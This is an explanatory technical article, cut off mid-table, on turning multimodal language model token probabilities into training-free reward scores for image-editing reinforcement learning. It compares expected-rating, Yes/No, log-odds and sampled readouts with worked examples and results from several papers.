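# Multimodal language model logits as a training-free reward signal, and the control of scoring noise

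## The method and the ideas behind it

An image-editing model takes a picture and a written instruction, such as "change the car to red", and produces a new picture. Developers can improve such a model by having it edit the same picture several times, scoring the results, and training it towards the edits with better scores. Scoring is difficult because human raters are slow and expensive, and a simple program that counts red pixels cannot distinguish a repainted car from a red smear across the street. One solution is to score the edits with a multimodal language model, which takes both images and text as input and produces text one small piece at a time.

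Li, Liu and colleagues, a team from Peking University and the company Rabbitpre AI, published the Edit-R1 method in *UniWorld-V2* (October 2025). They prompted a multimodal language model to rate each edit from 0 to 5, then computed a score from the probabilities of all six possible ratings instead of using the rating the model would have written. They used these scores to train three image editors, one of which is also called UniWorld-V2. Because some differences between scores were noise, they left out groups of images whose scores were all high and nearly equal.

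Two frameworks are called Edit-R1. The one by Li and colleagues works from probabilities. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) built the other at ByteDance and describe it in *Leveraging Verifier-Based Reinforcement Learning in Image Editing*. It uses a scoring model that they trained themselves and that writes out its reasoning.

### From pictures to probabilities

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. Images must be converted to the same form. Qwen2.5-VL, an open family of multimodal models from the Chinese company Alibaba, uses a common method, described in the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025). A vision encoder cuts the image into small patches, 14 pixels apart, and computes features for them. A smaller network then merges groups of these features and converts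 them to vectors of the same length as the text embeddings. These vectors enter the language model's context like the embedding of any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) summarises.

The merging probably loses some detail. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens, so each token covers 56 by 56 pixels. This could matter a good deal for edited images, because the model has to compare two pictures and notice small differences. In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that multimodal models were generally better at judging whether an edit followed the instruction than whether the rest of the picture had stayed the same. They attribute this to the fine-grained comparison that the second task requires, but they did not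 test whether image compression plays a part.

With the pictures and the prompt in its context, the language model computes a raw number for every token in its vocabulary. These numbers are the logits, and a higher logit means a more probable next token. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that only the tokens "3", "4" and "5" had any real chance, with logits of 1, 3 and 4. Their exponentials are about 2.7, 20.1 and 54.6, which gives probabilities of about 3.5%, 26% and 70.5%. In ordinary use, a program draws one token in these proportions (or takes the likeliest), adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one. The draw discards everything else in the distribution. Edit-R1 keeps it and takes the average rating,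 weighted by the probabilities, as the score.

### Judges, rewards and groups

A model in this scoring role is called a judge. Its score is the reward, which training tries to increase, and the model being trained is the policy. In Edit-R1, the policy is an image editor. For each edit, the judge receives the original picture, the edited picture, the instruction and a list of requirements. The prompt defines 0 as an edit to the wrong object or a complete failure to meet the requirements, and 5 as a correct edit of high visual quality. It does not describe the ratings in between.

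Supervised training needs a correct answer for the model to copy, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to score the model's output. A raw score is hard to interpret alone, because 0.7 may be poor for an easy instruction and excellent for a difficult one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm first applied to language models, addresses this by comparing outputs for the same input. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes the procedure. The policy produces a group of outputs for one input, and a reward model scores each of them. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The update then makes outputs that scored above the mean more likely and those below it less likely. Older methods needed a second network to estimate the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's mean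 instead.

For example, a policy might make four attempts at "change the car to red". The first is clean, two leave a door in the old colour, and the last repaints a house. If the scores are 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the normalised values are +1, +0.33, +0.33 and −1.67. The last attempt has the largest effect on the update, which moves the policy away from that edit.

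### How an editor makes an image from noise

The editors in Edit-R1 use flow matching. During training, a program blends a real picture $x_0$ with random noise $x_1$ in some proportion $t$, so that $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, and a neural network learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, which points from the picture to the noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise at $t = 1$ and subtracts a little of the predicted velocity at each step, until it reaches a clean picture at $t = 0$. In an editor, the network also takes the original picture and the instruction as inputs, which steer every step towards, for example, the same street with a red car in it. Different starting noise leads to a different edit, so a single instruction can produce a group of edits.

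Group comparison does not carry over to a flow model without extra work. A language model supplies an exact probability for any text it produces, and an algorithm can raise that probability directly. Calculating the exact probability of an image from a flow model takes too much computation. Flow-GRPO, which Liu and colleagues credit as the first successful use of GRPO for visual generation, adds fresh randomness at each step, which makes the step's probability easy to calculate. Liu and colleagues count more than 200 papers on Flow-GRPO and its descendants since mid-2025, in fields from video to speech. They also explain that images are harder than text because one image takes dozens to hundreds of steps, the reward often arrives only at the end, and visual reward models are easier to exploit.

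Edit-R1 instead uses *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which drops the step-by-step probabilities and works with finished images and their scores. It modifies the ordinary flow-matching objective so that the predicted velocity moves towards well-scored images and away from badly scored ones. The badly scored images were needed, because training on the well-scored ones alone made the model collapse. Zheng, Chen and colleagues report that DiffusionNFT was 3 to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO in head-to-head comparisons. It also works with any sampling program, including fast ones, which is useful when every update needs a new batch of images.

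### The problem Edit-R1 set out to solve

Li and colleagues started from a weakness of supervised training. An image-editing model normally learns from triples of original picture, instruction and finished edit, and they argue that it overfits to the patterns in those examples. Sometimes it ignores a complicated instruction and reproduces the input, because most edits leave most of the picture unchanged and a copy is already close to the target.

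Reinforcement learning could avoid relying on fixed examples, but only with a reward that works for any instruction. An edit that follows "change the car to red" must recolour one object and leave everything else unchanged, while an edit that removes the car must fill its place with a believable stretch of street. Other users want a new background, different letters on a sign or a person in another pose. A reward model for one of these tasks is of little use for the others.

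Luo and colleagues also named the lack of a suitable reward function as the main obstacle to reinforcement learning for image editing, and in 2026 Guo and colleagues still described the lack of a robust general reward model as a key bottleneck. Both teams responded by training a reward model. Luo and colleagues built a set of 70,000 samples, with scores from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Guo and colleagues generated about two million candidate edits for the first stage of their training and collected about 10,000 human preference pairs for the second. *EditReward* (2025) reports that its training raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model from 40.48% to 63.97% on GenAI-Bench, a test of agreement with human preferences.

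Li and colleagues did not fine-tune the judge. They reasoned that a good dataset is costly to build when the edits are so diverse, and that fine-tuning on a poor one can bias the judge or make it lose existing abilities.

Results from Luo and colleagues are evidence against their choice. Without extra training, Qwen2.5-VL-72B agreed with human preferences on only about 61% of pairs, and it did worse than chance at judging whether an edit had preserved the rest of the picture. Luo and colleagues also report that rewards from such models often made training unstable or caused the policy to collapse. The largest judge in Edit-R1 has 32 billion parameters, less than half as many as the model they tested. However, they asked for written reasoning followed by a written number, and Edit-R1 uses neither, so part of the failure may come from how they obtained the score rather than from what the model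 can perceive.

*JoyAI-Image* (2026) describes using a language model as the judge as the common choice in reinforcement learning for image editing. Its developers also used DiffusionNFT.

### What "training-free" means

"Training-free" applies only to the judge. Li and colleagues left the judge's weights unchanged and collected no scored edits to train it. They did train the policy, using 24 A100 graphics processors for FLUX.1 Kontext [Dev], an editor from Black Forest Labs, 48 for Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit [2509] and 72 for UniWorld-V2. The judge ran on a single machine.

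The judge has already been trained for general purposes. *A failure of Imagination* recounts that Qwen2.5-VL's developers, for example, trained the whole model in one stage to answer questions about images. A training-free reward depends on whether such abilities extend to rating edits. It also requires some human design. In Edit-R1, the prompt has a base part with general editing requirements and a second part specific to the type of task.

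A drawback of fixed weights is that the judge's mistakes also stay fixed. If it overrates shiny cars, it will do so throughout training, which gives the policy many opportunities to learn to make its cars shinier.

### One round of training

The policy produces its own edits during training, so the training data doesn't need target images. Li and colleagues gathered 27,572 samples, each with an original picture and an instruction. The pictures came from LAION, a large public collection of web images; LexArt, a dataset of images containing text; and the team's earlier UniWorld-V1 data. For the LAION data, they removed objects with very small or very large bounding boxes and used Qwen2.5-VL-32B to check whether the instructions made sense.

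Some tasks needed special preparation. For text editing, the team changed random characters in words. For another task, they drew a red box around an object and generated instructions to adjust, remove or replace it. Two other tasks involved clothing from virtual try-on pictures, and their data had so little variety that the team used only 600 samples for each. The team counts nine task types, but their list has ten entries.

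For a photograph of a car and the instruction "change the car to red", one round goes roughly as follows:

1. The editor makes 12 versions of the photograph. To save time, it takes only six steps per image and works at 512 by 512 pixels.
2. The judge receives each version together with the original and the prompt. Its probabilities for the tokens "0" to "5" give a score, which the program rescales to lie between 0 and 1.
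3. A filter checks the 12 scores as a group. If their average is high and they hardly differ, the group has no influence on the update. Li and colleagues use this very instruction as their example: recolouring a car is easy, most versions succeed, and the small differences between their scores are no reliable guide to quality.
4. If the group passes the filter, the program compares each score with the group's average, and DiffusionNFT adjusts the editor.

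The published settings list 24 groups, presumably per round, which would mean the judge scores 288 images each round. A copy of the editor that lags slightly behind the trained version then generates the next images. No person reviews the edits during training, and there is no reference picture of the red car to compare them with, so the judge's score is the only measure of an edit's quality that the editor is trained on.

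## Reading a score from the logits

A judge computes new logits at every position of its answer, so reading a score requires knowing which position holds the rating and which tokens count as ratings. Edit-R1's prompt specifies both. As printed in *UniWorld-V2*, it sets a rating scale of 0 to 5 and ends with a response format consisting of the word "Score", a colon, and the rating in double square brackets.

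If the judge could answer freely, its first word might be "The" or "This", and the logits of the digits at that position would carry little information about the edit. After the word "Score" and the opening brackets, hardly anything but a digit fits. A program can reach this position by writing the opening of the answer itself, so that the next token is the rating, or by letting the judge write the answer and then finding the digit. Li and colleagues treat the answer as one token long, which suggests the first method, but they do not describe this step. The judge writes no reasoning in either case, so a score takes little more computation than one pass through the model.

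### The expected rating

The program takes the logits of the six tokens "0" to "5", here $z_0$ to $z_5$, and applies softmax to them alone:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=0}^{5} e^{z_j}}$$

It then multiplies each rating by its probability and adds up the results, which gives the expected rating:

$$s = \sum_{k=0}^{5} k \, p_k$$

To bring this number between 0 and 1, the program subtracts the lowest possible rating and divides by the distance between the lowest and the highest. On a scale from 0 to 5 this only means dividing by 5:

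$$\bar{s} = \frac{s - 0}{5 - 0} = \frac{s}{5}$$

Suppose that an editor has made two attempts at "change the car to red", and the judge's probabilities are as follows.

| | "0" | "1" | "2" | "3" | "4" | "5" | Expected rating | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 4.16 | 0.832 |
| Image B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 3.80 | 0.76 |

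For image A, the sum is 0.02 × 2 + 0.10 × 3 + 0.58 × 4 + 0.30 × 5 = 4.16. The most likely rating is 4 for both images, so a program that kept only this rating would give both a score of 0.8. If it sampled one rating for each image, A would score higher about 42% of the time, B would score higher about 18% of the time, and they would tie otherwise. The expected rating is always higher for A, because A has twice as much probability on "5" and less than half as much on "3".

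A little calculus shows which logits matter. The derivative of the score with respect to one logit is

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial z_k} = p_k \,(k - s)$$

For image A, raising the logit of "5" by 0.1 therefore raises the expected rating by about 0.1 × 0.30 × 0.84, or 0.025. The logit of "0" has practically no effect because its probability is close to zero. If the judge is overconfident and puts nearly all the probability on "4", no logit has much effect, because $p_k$ is tiny for every other rating and $k - s$ is tiny for "4". Such a judge's score is hardly finer than a written rating.

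The average also loses information. An edit rated 4 with probability 1 gets the same score as one rated 3 or 5 with probability 0.5 each, although the second may have a flaw that the judge only partly detects. The formula also treats the ratings as evenly spaced, so a move from 0 to 1 counts as much as a move from 4 to 5, although the prompt doesn't define the intermediate ratings.

### Earlier uses of the same idea

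G-Eval, a 2023 method for evaluating written text such as summaries, already averaged ratings in this way. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the judge first writes a list of evaluation steps for the task and then rates the text from 1 to 5. A program averages the five possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. *SAGEval* (2024), which adopts the formula, explains that it is used because the ratings a judge writes out tend to cluster on a few values and produce many ties. The last step in the *Guide* is to divide the average by 5, the highest rating, which makes the worst possible score 0.2. The rescaling in Edit-R1 would make it 0.

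Q-Bench brought the idea to images, with words in place of numbers. It tests how well multimodal models judge the low-level appearance of a picture, meaning properties such as blur and noise. According to *Q-Bench+* (2024), an extension of the test, models that had to describe the quality of an image answered "good" 78% of the time and "poor" 20% of the time. Written answers of this kind sort images into two heaps and cannot rank them within a heap. The test therefore applies softmax to the logits of these two words and uses the probability of "good" as the score:

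$$p_{\text{good}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{good}}}}{e^{z_{\text{good}}} + e^{z_{\text{poor}}}}$$

*Q-Bench+* prefers this direct question to a request for a number, which it describes as less general and more biased. The score measures how good the picture looks, which would not be enough for an editing reward. If the instruction were to change the color of a blue car, a sharp, well-lit photograph of the car still blue could score well even though the edit failed.

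VQAScore, introduced in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), measures whether an image matches a description. It inserts the description into the question "Does this figure show '...'? Please answer yes or no." and uses the model's probability of answering "Yes" as the score. *DEPICT* (2026), a metric for text-to-image models, includes VQAScore with its original wording as one term, alongside more detailed yes/no questions about the image's content.

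### Yes, No and the log-odds

Li and colleagues built a Yes/No judge as an alternative to their 0-to-5 scale. Its prompt asks whether the edit was successful. "Yes" requires that the editor changed the correct object, met all the requirements and produced a picture of high visual quality, and a single failure is enough for "No". The program applies softmax to the two logits:

$$p_{\text{Yes}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{No}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}})}}$$

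The Yes/No probability is the probability that an edit passes a test, not a measure of how good the edit is. A red car with one blue door fails the test, and so does a blue car in front of a red house. A judge that applied the prompt strictly would give both a probability near 0, while a judge scoring from 0 to 5 could give the first a 3 and the second a 0. In practice, the Yes/No probability may still rise with quality, because a borderline edit makes both answers plausible. When Li and colleagues compared the readouts with human preferences, the 0-to-5 score agreed with people more often.

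The log-odds use the same two logits without the final squeeze into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\ell = \log \frac{p_{\text{Yes}}}{p_{\text{No}}} = z_{\text{Yes}} - z_{\text{No}}$$

Log-odds have no upper or lower limit. A rise in probability from 0.500 to 0.509 adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while a rise from 0.990 to 0.999 adds 2.3. Probabilities and log-odds put images in the same order, and for some purposes only the order matters. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) used text-only judges to pick out wrong answers to mathematics problems for review. They point out that any strictly increasing transformation of a score leaves such a selection unchanged.

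A training method that subtracts the group's mean from each score also uses the distances between scores, so the choice between probabilities and log-odds matters here. It matters most for scores near the ends of the range, where Gulati and Wunder found 68% to 96% of their Yes/No probabilities, depending on the model and the problem set. Log-odds spread these scores out, but they enlarge errors as well as real differences in quality.

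### TOPReward: the probability of "True"

A robot that is learning to fold a towel benefits from feedback during the task as well as at the end. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, obtain it from the log-probability of one word. Their prompt begins with the video, followed by a statement that the video shows a robot completing a certain task. It then asks whether the statement is True and breaks off after "The answer is:". The reward for the video up to time $t$ is

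$$r_t = \log p(\text{"True"} \mid \text{video up to } t, \text{ instruction})$$

The program repeats this for longer and longer opening stretches of the video, running the model once on each. If the method works, the reward is low while the robot is still reaching for the towel and rises as the folds appear. Computing $r_t$ requires no later frames. For their progress curves, however, Chen and colleagues rescaled the rewards using the lowest and highest values of the whole video, which is possible only after the whole video has been scored.

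Chen and colleagues chose "True" by comparing successful and failed attempts. Its average probability at the final frame differed more between the two than any other token's, and it is a single token in the vocabularies of the models they tested. This choice required some attempts with known outcomes, but no model was trained on them. They also tried using the probability of the whole instruction, adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, but this worked less well. They suspect that any object in view makes its own name more likely. If the task is to peel an apple, an apple on the table would raise the probability of the word "apple" whether or not the robot has peeled it.

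Chen and colleagues mainly compared their method with GVL, an earlier training-free method that shuffles a video's frames and has the model write a completion percentage for each one. They measured the rank correlation between the estimated progress and the true order of the frames, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They tested on 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot recordings, and on 497 successful episodes covering 113 tasks from their own ManiRewardBench.

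| Model | Open X: written percentages (GVL) | Open X: "True" | ManiRewardBench: written percentages (GVL) | ManiRewardBench: "True" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | −0.019 | 0.525 | −0.003 | 0.619 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.218 | 0.874 | 0.316 | 0.942 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.572 | 0.430 | – | – |

The difference is very large for the two open models. Molmo2's written percentages did not track how far a task had progressed, but its probability of "True" contained a usable signal. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the method scored slightly higher than Robometer-4B, a model trained to estimate robot progress, which reached 0.838 and 0.858 on the two collections.

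These correlations overstate how much the model understands, because they reward any score that rises with time. A program that ignored the pictures and counted frames would reach a perfect 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and ran further tests. In one, they paired 150 videos of successful attempts with the right instruction and then with instructions from other tasks. The average log-probability fell from −1.68 to −5.04, or from a probability of about 19% to 0.6%, so the reward clearly depends on the instruction. But the raw probability can't be read as the chance that the robot has finished, because it was only about 19% for completed tasks with the right instruction.

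Chen and colleagues also tested whether the logits could distinguish 150 successful attempts from 129 failed ones. They added two quantities, after putting them on a common scale, instead of using the log-probability of "True" alone. The first was how much the log-odds of "True" against "False" rose from the first three stretches of a video to the last three, and the second was the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" for the full video. The AUROC, the probability that a random success scores higher than a random failure, was 0.939 with Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.965 with the 32-billion-parameter version. Robometer-4B reached 0.930. Counting frames would not separate successes from failures, so these results are stronger evidence than the correlations are that the token probabilities reflect what happens in the video.

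Chen and colleagues also used the rewards to train real robots, by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. They recorded 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks and trained a policy to imitate them, giving more weight to steps at which the reward rose. A step got a weight of 1.22 if the log-probability rose by 1 and 0.82 if it fell by 1, with a maximum of 2. The weighted version did better than plain imitation on all six tasks. On "place doll in box" it scored 10 out of 10 instead of 7, and on "put pen into cup" 6.33 instead of 5.67 (the scores include credit for partly completed trials). With ten trials per task, the smaller gains could easily be due to chance. The policy also could not learn to exploit the judge, because the judge scored only the fixed demonstrations and not the policy's own attempts.

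The method is sensitive to how the prompt is formatted. Chat models normally receive text inside a template, with markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. When Chen and colleagues added such a template without changing the question's wording, the average correlation fell from 0.945 to 0.500 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.652 to 0.523 for Molmo2-8B. This is likely because "True" then had to begin a new message, which could start in many other ways, rather than continue an unfinished sentence. Google's interface for Gemini always applies a template, which Chen and colleagues think may partly explain why Gemini did worse with "True" than with written percentages.

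### Probability outside the score tokens

Some of the probability always goes to tokens that are not ratings, such as a space, a quotation mark or the start of a sentence. A program can rescale the probabilities of the score tokens to add up to 1, or it can use the probabilities over the whole vocabulary as they are. *UniWorld-V2* uses whole-vocabulary probabilities in the formula in its main text, but its appendix describes a softmax over the six rating tokens only. The two methods give nearly the same scores when the judge keeps to the format, but otherwise they can rank images differently. If 10% of the probability for image A went to other tokens and the rest kept its proportions, the unadjusted score would be 0.9 × 4.16, or 3.74, which is below image B's 3.80.

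The same thing can happen on other scales. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour in language models, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate answers from 0 to 100 for how well they match human values. The score is the sum of each number times its probability, with no adjustment for probability that falls on words. In the study's example, a probability of 60% for "30" and 40% for "40" gives 34. If a fifth of the probability went to words instead, and the two numbers kept their 60:40 ratio, the score would fall to 27.2 and the answer would wrongly look more harmful.

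Adjusting the probabilities removes this problem but can hide another. If the digits together have only 1% of the probability, the judge was about to write something else, perhaps that it cannot see a second image. The adjusted score still looks normal because it depends only on the proportions within that 1%. A program can catch this by recording the total probability of the score tokens and flagging images for which that total is low.

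VQAScore and TOPReward normalize the probability of "Yes" or "True" over the whole vocabulary rather than over only that token and its opposite. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.4, "No" has 0.1, and other tokens share the rest, the score is 0.4 over the whole vocabulary and 0.8 over "Yes" and "No" alone. The 0.4 reflects both the judge's verdict and its tendency to answer in the requested form.

### Several spellings, long numbers and the choice of scale

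A vocabulary usually contains several tokens for the same answer, such as "yes", "Yes" and "YES", each with and without a space in front. If the program reads only one of them, it misses whatever probability went to the others. Gulati and Wunder add up all the spellings before they compare the two answers. If $Y$ is the total probability of the tokens that count as "yes", and $N$ the total for "no", their score is

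$$\frac{Y}{Y + N}$$

Matching tokens by how they begin, rather than as whole words, counts too many tokens. In the vocabulary of Gemma 3, 765 tokens begin with "no" in some spelling, including "not" and "November". In tests, however, this changed the AUROC by at most about 0.001 compared with whole-word matching, presumably because "November" is never a likely answer to a yes/no question.

Ratings with more than one digit can cause much larger errors. Some vocabularies have a token for every number up to 100 and beyond, while others have only single-digit tokens, so "10" becomes "1" followed by "0". If a model rates an excellent edit on a scale from 0 to 10, with 90% probability on "10" and 10% on "9", the expected rating is 9.9. With single-digit tokens, a program that uses only the first token's probabilities gets 90% for "1" and 10% for "9", and computes 1.8.

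To avoid this, the program has to append the "1", run the model again and read the probability that a "0" comes next. The probability of "10" is then the product of the two probabilities. The published pseudocode for VQAScore would give a different result for an answer of more than one token, because it averages the log-probabilities of the tokens instead of adding them. An answer whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 would score 0.6 rather than 0.36. A one-token answer such as "Yes" gets the same score either way.

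Edit-R1 avoids the issue by using ratings from 0 to 5, each of which is a single digit. A longer scale would help less here than in a survey, because the expected rating can already fall between whole numbers. It would also require the judge to distinguish meaningfully between 71 and 74. Chen and colleagues chose a word instead of a number because they suspect that open models did badly with written percentages due to unreliable handling of numbers. Li and colleagues tested the logit score only with ratings from 0 to 5, so their results do not show which numerical scale is best.

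### Finding the rating after reasoning text

If the judge writes its reasoning first, the rating may come hundreds of tokens into the answer, and the program has to find it. The reasoning can contain other digits, as in "Step 2" or "5 charts", whose logits are unrelated to the rating. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, asked three multimodal judges to end their analysis with a line consisting of "Score:" and a number from 1 to 5. Their program takes the first valid digit after the colon in this line, which worked for at least 95% of the answers from two of the judges. If the line is missing, the program looks for a digit shortly after the word "score" or "rating", and failing that, it searches backwards from the end of the answer for any digit from 1 to 5. Kumar and colleagues checked 100 answers per judge by hand and found no errors, but they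 caution that the procedure may be less reliable for models that format their answers differently.

Even at the right position, the probabilities have a different meaning once there is reasoning in front of them. *G-VEval* (2024), a method that scores image and video captions with GPT-4o, expresses this in a formula. The probability of rating $i$ is an average over all the reasoning texts $R_j$ that the judge could have written:

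$$p(i) = \sum_j p(i \mid R_j)\, p(R_j)$$

A program that reads the logits after one piece of reasoning gets only $p(i \mid R_j)$. Suppose the judge has just written that the house behind the car has also turned red. The logits will then put almost all the probability on a low rating, even if the judge would have overlooked the house in half of its attempts. Only repeated runs would reveal this variation. *G-VEval* uses a single piece of reasoning and justifies this with its own experiments, in which the expected score varied very little from one piece to another. That result would need to be tested for other judges and for edited images. Edit-R1 avoids the question by asking for the rating straight away, without any reasoning first.

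### Interfaces that return only the top 20

A team that runs an open model on its own machines can read the logit of any token, but commercial interfaces often return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens, typically 20, so a rating may be missing. Kumar and colleagues had this problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash in fewer than 0.5% of cases. They gave the missing ratings a probability of 0.00001, or a log-probability of about −11.5. Using −9 or −15 instead made no measurable difference to their results. Gulati and Wunder simulated the 20-token limit with open models, and it changed the AUROC by less than 0.0001. At most 7 of 4,883 records had neither answer in the top 20, and they gave those records a neutral score of 0.5.

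The formula predicts this for expected ratings, because a rating outside the top 20 usually has too little probability to move the average. Log-odds are more sensitive to the substitute value. If "Yes" is almost certain and "No" is missing from the list, the log-odds are about 9 with a substitute value of −9 and about 15 with −15. The size of the reward for the clearest successes would then depend on a number that the programmer chose arbitrarily.

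## Logit scores compared with sampled scores

If a program asked the judge for a written rating of image A a thousand times, it would collect about 580 fours, 300 fives, 100 threes and 20 twos, and their average would be close to 4.16. The program can compute 4.16 from the logits in one pass. As long as the judge writes no reasoning, a logit score is the average that sampled scores approach as the number of samples grows.

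This holds only if the draws use the probabilities unchanged. Most programs let the user set a temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower one raises the probability of the most likely token. At 0.5, the averages for images A and B would approach 4.18 and 3.92 instead of 4.16 and 3.80, so the gap would shrink from 0.36 to 0.26. At 0, the program always takes the most likely rating.

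### What random draws add to the error

Let $q$ be the rating that careful human raters would give an edit, $s$ the judge's expected rating and $S$ a single written rating. The error of the written rating then has two parts:

$$S - q = (S - s) + (s - q)$$

The first part is the luck of the draw. It averages zero, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \sum_k p_k (k - s)^2$$

which is 0.45 for image A and 0.62 for image B. The second part is the judge's own error. A logit score removes the first part completely and leaves the second exactly as it was.

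For close calls, the first part can be much larger than the difference that the program is trying to measure. The standard deviations are 0.67 for A and 0.79 for B, while the gap between the expected ratings is 0.36. That is why single draws rank A first only 42% of the time and tie the two images another 40%. With $n$ draws each, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.45 + 0.62}{n}} \approx \frac{1.04}{\sqrt{n}}$$

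Averaging five sampled ratings per image reduces the standard error to 0.46, which is still larger than the score gap. The gap reaches two standard errors at about 34 ratings per image. At that rate, one training round of 288 images would need nearly 9,800 sampled ratings, while the logit score needs 288 passes.

If people would prefer image B, however, the logit score ranks the images incorrectly every time, whereas a single draw would rank them correctly 18% of the time. Reading the logits makes the judge's results repeatable, including its errors. Over a long training run, these repeated errors may matter more than the noise from sampling, which varies from round to round and partly cancels out.

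### Taking the likeliest rating

A program can also avoid random draws by setting the temperature to 0, but images A and B then tie at 4. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a theorem about judges of text. Two answers can get the same whole-number score even though their rating distributions have different entropies (a measure of spread) and different expected ratings. Images A and B are an example, with entropies of 1.42 and 1.64 bits.

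The theorem shows only that such pairs exist. It does not show that the difference between the expected ratings reflects quality.

*TrustJudge* measured how often a judge contradicts itself, using about 10,800 pairs of answers. A judge contradicts itself if it scores one answer higher but does not prefer that answer when comparing the two side by side. It also contradicts itself if it gives both answers the same score but prefers one in the direct comparison.

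| Judge | Written rating from 1 to 5 | Weighted average as in G-Eval | TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.73% | 25.31% | 23.75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.32% | 15.77% | 14.89% |
| GPT-4o | 27.95% | 23.18% | 22.60% |

TrustJudge's score is an expected rating on a 100-point scale, computed from probabilities that add up to 1 over the score tokens. G-Eval's simpler average, which does not adjust the probabilities, already achieved most of the improvement. Part of the improvement also comes from how a contradiction is defined, because scores with decimals rarely tie.

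A judge's scores can also be consistent but wrong. On the 5-point scale, TrustJudge's score was closer than the written rating to a human-reviewed reference in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the judge, which is little better than chance. Averaging may therefore improve the order of the answers without bringing the individual scores much closer to human ones.

The team also used the scores to choose training data for two small language models. Llama-3.1-8B won 24.16% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 (805 questions judged by GPT-4o) when the data was chosen with the averaged 100-point scores, and 20.93% when it was chosen with written 5-point ratings. Qwen2.5-7B won 18.76% and 15.09%, respectively. This is some evidence that the finer signal helps in training, but the team changed the scale and the readout together, so the results don't show which change raised the win rates.

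### How much of the advantage comes from ties

In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared the two readouts more systematically. They tested four text judges (GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters) on two datasets of answer pairs with known human preferences. The judges rated each answer alone, rated both answers in one prompt, or named the better one, each with and without reasoning. The mean of the distribution was more accurate than its mode, the most likely rating, in 92 of 120 comparisons, counting the datasets' subsets separately.

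For answers rated alone on a scale from 1 to 9, without reasoning, two of the judges had these results on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs:

| Judge | Accuracy of the mode | Accuracy of the mean | Pairs tied on the mode | Accuracy of the mean on those pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% | 69% |

The table shows how much the ties contribute. A tie earned half a point in this test, so GPT-4o's mode scored 50% on the 17% of pairs it tied, while the mean scored 72% on them. That difference accounts for 0.17 × 0.22, or 3.7 percentage points, of the mean's total gain of 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 points out of 7.1. With these two judges, nearly all of the mean's advantage came from pairs that the mode could not separate, and the two readouts were about equally good on the other pairs.

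On a longer scale of 1 to 99, the mode still tied on 20% of pairs with GPT-4o as the judge and 24% with Llama. This fits the observation in *SAGEval* that written ratings cluster on a few values. Even small shifts in probability between two numbers change the mean, so it does not depend on the judge using the whole scale.

Wang, Zhang and Choi also tested whether the distribution holds information beyond its mean. They lowered each score according to how far the distribution spreads below its mean, which penalises an answer that might have a serious flaw. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 88.0% to 88.4% with GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% with Llama. Accuracy on MT-Bench, the other collection, hardly changed. The shape of the distribution therefore seems to add little beyond the mean, at least for models that judge text.

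### Edit-R1's human study

Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on edited images. They collected 800 edits from 200 combinations of picture and instruction. Three annotators compared each pair of edits of the same picture and chose the one that better fulfilled the instruction, or marked the two as equivalent. The team accepted a label if two annotators agreed. If all three disagreed, two more people judged the pair, and the team discarded it unless at least three of the five gave the same answer.

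Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge's preference matched the human one. *UniWorld-V2* reports it for six methods, including UnifiedReward, a reward model that another team trained and Li and colleagues used unchanged. The last column below is inferred from the percentages and is not in the paper.

| Method | Pairwise accuracy | Implied number of correct pairs out of 194 |
|---|---|---|
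| Logit score, 0 to 5 | 74.74% | 145 |
| Yes/No logits | 67.01% | 130 |
| UnifiedReward | 65.46% | 127 |
| Logit score after reasoning | 63.40% | 123 |
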